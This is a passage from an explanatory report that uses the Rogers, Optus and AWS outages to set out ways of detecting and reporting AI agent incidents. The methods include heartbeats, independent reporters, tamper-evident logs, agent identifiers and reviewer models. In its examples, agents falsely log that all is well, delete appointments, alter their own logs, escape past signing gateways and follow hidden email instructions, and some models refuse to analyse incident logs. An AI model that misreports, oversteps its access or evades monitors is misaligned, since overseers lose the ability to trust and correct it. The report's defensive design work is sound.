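The Rogers outage lasted much longer, partly because it cut off the people who had to fix it. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a network upgrade early on 8 July 2022, when Rogers staff deleted a filter from the settings of some of its routers. Without it, these routers sent more data to the routers at the core of the network than the core could process, and the core crashed. Mobile, home phone and internet services all ran through the same core. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call the emergency number, 9-1-1.

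The change was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk formula lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded. By the sixth phase the rating was low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior managers. The earlier successes were weak evidence that this phase was safe, because it involved a different and more dangerous change. An operator could make the same mistake by relaxing its supervision of an AI agent after a few uneventful weeks and then giving it a new kind of task.

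Rogers staff relied on the company's own phone and internet services to contact each other. Engineers working remotely could not reach the network they used for repairs because it also depended on the core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending competitors' SIM cards to its remote sites so that staff there could make calls. At first, nobody could read the error logs on the failed routers. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and technicians first investigated the wrong one.

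| Eastern time, 8 July | Time since the filter was deleted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4:43 a.m. | 0 | Staff delete the filter |
| 6:00 a.m. | 1 h 17 min | Rogers' chief technology officer tells his counterparts at Bell and TELUS |
| 8:39 a.m. | 3 h 56 min | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks |
| 8:54 a.m. | 4 h 11 min | Rogers tells customers on Twitter |
| 9:25 a.m. | 4 h 42 min | Pelmorex, which distributes public emergency alerts, contacts Rogers after media reports |
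| 11:19 a.m. | 6 h 36 min | Rogers notifies Pelmorex and the regulator |
| Early evening | About 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |

Rogers said it could not notify the 9-1-1 networks earlier because its operations centre had no connection, but this doesn't fully explain the delay. Rogers' chief technology officer had reached Bell and TELUS, which both run 9-1-1 networks, at 6:00 a.m., more than two and a half hours before the formal notice. Someone at Rogers evidently had a working phone or email account, but the company still waited for the operations centre to send the notice. Xona Partners point out that anyone Rogers had designated could have sent it, and recommend designating someone who is not also busy with repairs.

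The outage also shows how a test can appear to succeed. About 15 minutes after first contacting Rogers, Pelmorex sent out an emergency alert for Langham, Saskatchewan. Rogers' message centre received the alert, but Rogers could not deliver it to customers' phones. If Pelmorex had counted alerts as delivered once they reached the message centre, it would have recorded this one as a success.

Rogers has since built a separate network for managing its equipment, bought backup connections from other companies and given its incident staff phones that work on other networks. It also decided to separate the mobile core from the core for home and business lines, which should keep one fault from disabling both.

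### Canada's new deadlines

In 2022 no rule required Rogers to tell the 9-1-1 networks or Pelmorex about such an outage. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), introduced a temporary reporting duty on 8 March 2023 and decided on a permanent version in September 2025. The permanent version (CRTC, 2025) requires phone and internet companies to notify the regulator and the federal industry department within two hours of becoming aware of a major outage, and to send a full report within 30 days of restoring service.

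An outage of ordinary phone or internet service counts as major if it lasts at least 30 minutes and the number of users multiplied by the minutes lost reaches 600,000. For example, 10,000 users without service for an hour would be enough. The loss of service to a remote or isolated community can also count, even if few people live there.

The permanent rules were due to start on 4 November 2025. Two of the regulator's letters, CRTC's *Telecom* (2025) and *Telecom* (2026), show that several companies asked for a delay and that applications to change the decision were still open in March 2026.

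If the two-hour limit had applied in 2022, Rogers would have had to notify the regulator by 8:00 a.m., since its chief technology officer knew about the outage by 6:00. The limit would have helped the emergency services less. Companies must tell emergency call centres about a 9-1-1 outage within 30 minutes, but the CRTC's *Notification of major service outages* limits this duty to outages that affect only 9-1-1. If all phone service fails, as it did at Rogers, the regulator only encourages companies to tell the call centres within 30 minutes, even though the failure is more serious. The regulator worries that urgent notices take staff away from repairs, but a two-line warning to call centres would take very little time.

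Companies send their notices to the regulator by email, which may be unavailable during a large outage. US rules require phone companies to warn emergency call centres by both phone and email, according to Xona Partners. This makes the warning more likely to arrive, provided the company's phones and email don't depend on the same network.

### The emergency calls that failed at Optus

The Optus outage affected fewer people but was harder to detect. On 18 September 2025, a failed firewall upgrade left many customers unable to reach Australia's emergency number, Triple Zero, for about 13 hours. Officials linked the failure to at least two deaths. Optus said that ordinary calls were still connecting and no alarm showed that emergency calls were failing, so it learned about the problem from customers. Its first notices to the authorities that afternoon greatly understated the number of failed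 calls.

Total call traffic is a poor way to check that an emergency line works, because emergency calls are a small part of it. If one call in 1,000 is to the emergency number and all of those calls fail, the total falls by only 0.1%, less than it normally varies from hour to hour. Optus could have caught the fault by monitoring emergency calls separately, or by arranging regular test calls to Triple Zero from each region.

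### Three kinds of failing reporter

A reporter here can be a person, a company or a piece of software, and it can fail in three ways. It can stop visibly, by showing an error or failing to start, so people know they need another way to report. It can fall silent, which looks the same as having nothing to report. Or it can send false messages, so it appears to be working and the recipient has no obvious reason to check.

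An AWS outage in October 2025 shows why false messages need a different remedy. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that the support centre switched to another region as intended. AWS had also designed the centre to bypass the system that holds customers' account information if requests to that system failed. But the system returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the bypass did not work, and customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours.

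| Kind of failure | Example from the outages | Example with an AI agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops visibly | AWS staff could not update the status of individual services in 2017 | The agent crashes and its screen shows an error | A backup channel that staff have practised using |
| Falls silent | Pelmorex heard nothing from Rogers until it asked | The agent's alert tool loses its login, and nobody notices | A regular signal whose absence raises an alarm |
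| Sends false messages | The account system gave AWS's support centre invalid answers | The hospital's calendar agent logs that everything is in order | A check against evidence from another source |

During the 2017 outage, AWS's staff knew that they could not update the dashboard, but a customer who missed the banner and looked up a single service would have found a status from before the outage. A status page can reduce this risk by showing the time of its last successful check and marking a status as unknown when that check is too old.

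### How a heartbeat works

A *heartbeat* is a regular signal whose absence raises an alarm. Suppose an agent's software sends a signal every minute, and a computer elsewhere raises an alarm after three signals in a row fail to arrive. Detection then takes from about two minutes, if the software stops just before a signal is due, to about three minutes, if it stops just after sending one, plus any time the computer waits for a late signal.

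Signals also get lost when nothing is wrong. If each has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing three given signals in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. At one signal a minute, each agent would cause a false alarm every 701 days on average, and an operator with 1,000 agents would get about 1.4 false alarms a day. An alarm after two misses instead of three would come a minute sooner, but each agent would then cause a false alarm about once a week.

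These figures are optimistic because signals often fail together. If the connection drops for five minutes, every agent using it will miss five signals in a row, and 1,000 agents could set off 1,000 alarms at once. Software can combine these into one alarm about the connection, but somebody still has to check whether any agents have also failed.

The receiver must not depend on the network it is monitoring. If Rogers had sent heartbeat signals to a 9-1-1 network over its own core, they would have stopped by 4:58 a.m., when the core routers could no longer carry traffic. With the settings above, the 9-1-1 network's operators would have had an alarm by about 5:01, more than three and a half hours before the notice from Rogers. They could then have started asking whether Rogers customers could call for help, even without knowing the cause of the outage.

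A heartbeat usually can't detect false reports. The program that sends it may be separate from the one doing the work, and may keep running after the work has gone wrong. Even if the agent sends the heartbeat itself, this shows only that the agent can still send signals. The hospital's calendar agent could have sent a heartbeat every minute while it deleted the 140 appointments. Only a separate check, such as a count of the bookings, would have raised an alarm.

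Operators also need to be careful about what an alarm does automatically. During the 2025 outage, some of AWS's health checks failed on healthy equipment. Automated systems then took that equipment out of service, which caused connection errors for customers. Engineers turned off part of this automation, and AWS planned to limit how much capacity the automation could remove. Similarly, an operator could pause one agent automatically after three missed signals but require a person's approval to pause all of them, particularly if a hospital depends on them.

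### Two reporters with a shared fault

A second reporter can catch failures that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of failures and their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). But the misses aren't independent if both reporters use the same login system, for example, because one fault there can disable both.

Suppose two reporters each miss 10% of failures, and a fifth of those misses come from causes that disable both. Each reporter then misses 2% of all failures for a shared reason and 8% for reasons of its own. The chance that both miss a failure is about 0.02 + 0.08², or 2.6%. This is more than two and a half times the 1% chance for independent reporters, even though each reporter still misses 10% of failures.

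The calculation assumes that a shared cause always disables both reporters, that their other misses are independent, and that the rates are the same for every type of failure. The last assumption is often wrong, since two monitors might detect nearly every crash but miss most cases of deception. The formula also simplifies how shared and separate misses overlap, which changes the result by only about 0.01 percentage points.

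The table shows how many of 1,000 failures would go unreported under these assumptions, with each reporter missing 100:

| Share of each reporter's misses that have a common cause | Missed by both of two reporters | Missed by all of three reporters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| One fifth | About 26 | About 21 |
| Half | About 53 | About 50 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

A third reporter is very useful if all three are independent, but adds little if they share a fault. Removing part of the shared cause can be more effective than improving each reporter separately. In the one-fifth case, where two reporters each miss 8% of incidents separately and 2% through a shared cause, halving the separate misses would lower the rate at which both miss to 2.2%. Halving the shared misses would lower it to 1.6%, even though each reporter's own record would improve less.

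Copies of a program running in different places can still fail together. The 2025 AWS outage began in a system that updates the internet addresses of a database service. AWS ran three copies of the updating program in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed. A rare timing error caused two of them to interfere with each other, which left the service without an address. None of the three copies could then apply an update, and engineers had to repair the address record by hand.

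### Logs an agent cannot alter

AI operators can reduce shared faults by keeping records that their agents can't change. An agent should not have the password for its own log storage or permission to delete entries. The operator should also copy each log entry off the agent's machine within seconds. If the operator copies the log only at midnight, an agent that gains control of the machine at noon has 12 hours to change it. OpenAI's late copy of its agents' message board carried the same risk.

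Numbering log entries makes deletions visible, because removing entry 503 leaves a gap between 502 and 504. To make changes visible too, the logging software can give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then changes its code, which no longer matches the one used in the next entry. An agent with full control of the log could recalculate all the later codes, so the software should regularly send the latest code to an outside company. A rewritten log will no longer match the code that company holds.

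These methods protect entries once they are written, but don't ensure that they are true. A secure log would preserve the payment agent's false note about a phone call. The operator therefore also needs records from the systems the agent uses, and access to those records during an incident. Rogers' error logs were little help while nobody could reach them.

### A separate alert path

Incident responders need a way to receive alerts that doesn't depend on the affected systems. For an AI operator, those systems may include the login service, the cloud account, the messaging app and the AI model itself, as well as the network. If staff respond to an escaped agent by disabling every account in the test environment, they may also disable the monitoring program they were using to track it.

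Relying on one model for several tasks can disrupt reporting even without an outage. An operator might use the same model to run its agents and to sort incoming reports. If the operator suspends that model after an incident, reports will pile up when staff most need to read them. Hugging Face had a related problem when commercial models refused to analyse its logs.

A simple backup, such as a text message sent through a different phone company, is enough to bring people together if it gives the time, the affected system and a number to call. Staff should also store a contact list outside the company's network so that they can still open it during an outage. The list should include the regulator and the owners of any systems that the company's agents can reach.

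The best test of a reporting channel is to turn off the normal systems during a drill and see whether the alert still arrives. Rogers trained its continuity team every year, but Xona Partners concluded from the missing backup connections that Rogers had not thoroughly practised its recovery plan. Such a drill would probably have revealed within minutes that most of the response team had Rogers phones.

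### A second reporter with its own duty

Better equipment won't help if a company decides not to report. A second organisation with its own evidence and duty to report can cover this case too. For an AI incident, that organisation could be the operator, an outside evaluator or the company hosting the agent's servers. The duty should apply even if the second organisation expects the provider to report.

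Canada's outage rules, by contrast, don't require a phone company to report an outage caused by another company's equipment, even if its own customers lose service. This avoids duplicate notices and leaves the report to the company most likely to know the cause. But if that company can't send a notice, the regulator may not hear from anyone. A reasonable compromise would be a very short notice from the company that relies on the equipment, such as "our customers in this area have lost service and the fault appears to be in another network".

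The second reporter also needs its own source of information. If a hospital learns about its agent only from the provider's dashboard, it will repeat any error on the dashboard, and a regulator that receives two matching reports may trust them too much. Each organisation could list on its form the records it used, so that an official can tell whether the two reports are based on the same log.

### Agent identifiers

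Outsiders can report only if they know whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes giving agents identifiers, somewhat like the registration numbers on cars. An identifier would distinguish one running agent from another and could link to information such as the agent's certifications or past incidents. The paper also discusses linking an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. With such a link, the German wiki's moderator could have sent one complaint to the right company.

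An identifier that agents type into a message would be easy to copy. A digital signature would be more reliable if the operator's gateway, the server that carries the agent's internet traffic, attached it. A website could check the signature without trusting the agent, and the agent would never hold the secret key needed to create it. Websites would also need to know where to send a report, so the list of contacts should not be on the provider's own servers, which might be down or under attack.

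This would work best for agents that stay within their operator's systems. An agent that escapes through an unmonitored connection would bypass the gateway and carry no signature, and one that uses a stolen account would look like the account's owner. Identifiers can't solve this unless websites refuse unsigned traffic, which would also shut out ordinary visitors. Identifiers would still help with the many incidents in which an agent misuses access its operator gave it.

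### When one AI model reviews another's logs

Many operators cannot read all of their agents' logs, so they use a second AI model to look for problems. This can catch a lot, but the two models may share more than the operator realises:

| What the agent and the reviewer share | How both can fail | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The log | A false or missing entry misleads the reviewer too | Give the reviewer records from the affected system |
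| The model, or similar training | Both accept the same weak evidence that a task is finished | Use a different developer's model and test it on known failures |
| Text from outside | Hidden instructions in an email influence the agent and then the reviewer | Remove the text, or check the agent's actions without it |
| The definition of an incident | Neither treats unauthorised reading of files as a problem | Have somebody outside the team write the reviewer's instructions |
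| The provider | One outage or faulty update affects both | Run a simple check on another company's servers |

Using a reviewer model from another company removes only some of these links. The reviewer still depends on the same log, and models from different companies may have learned similar tendencies from similar data. The reviewer was even less independent in METR's Hugging Face investigation, where one of the models involved in the attack analysed the transcripts.

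Before relying on a reviewer, an operator can measure how often it misses the same failures that the agent fails to report. The operator could prepare 1,000 test runs, each with a known failure, and record which failures each one misses. If each misses 100 and their misses are independent, both should miss about ten of the same failures. If both miss the same 50, the operator should look at what those cases have in common before paying for a third model.

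The comparison should also include a simple script. A script that counts hospital bookings will miss many problems that a model could recognise, such as an appointment moved to the wrong clinic. But the script and the agent are likely to miss different problems, and nothing the agent writes in its log can change the count.
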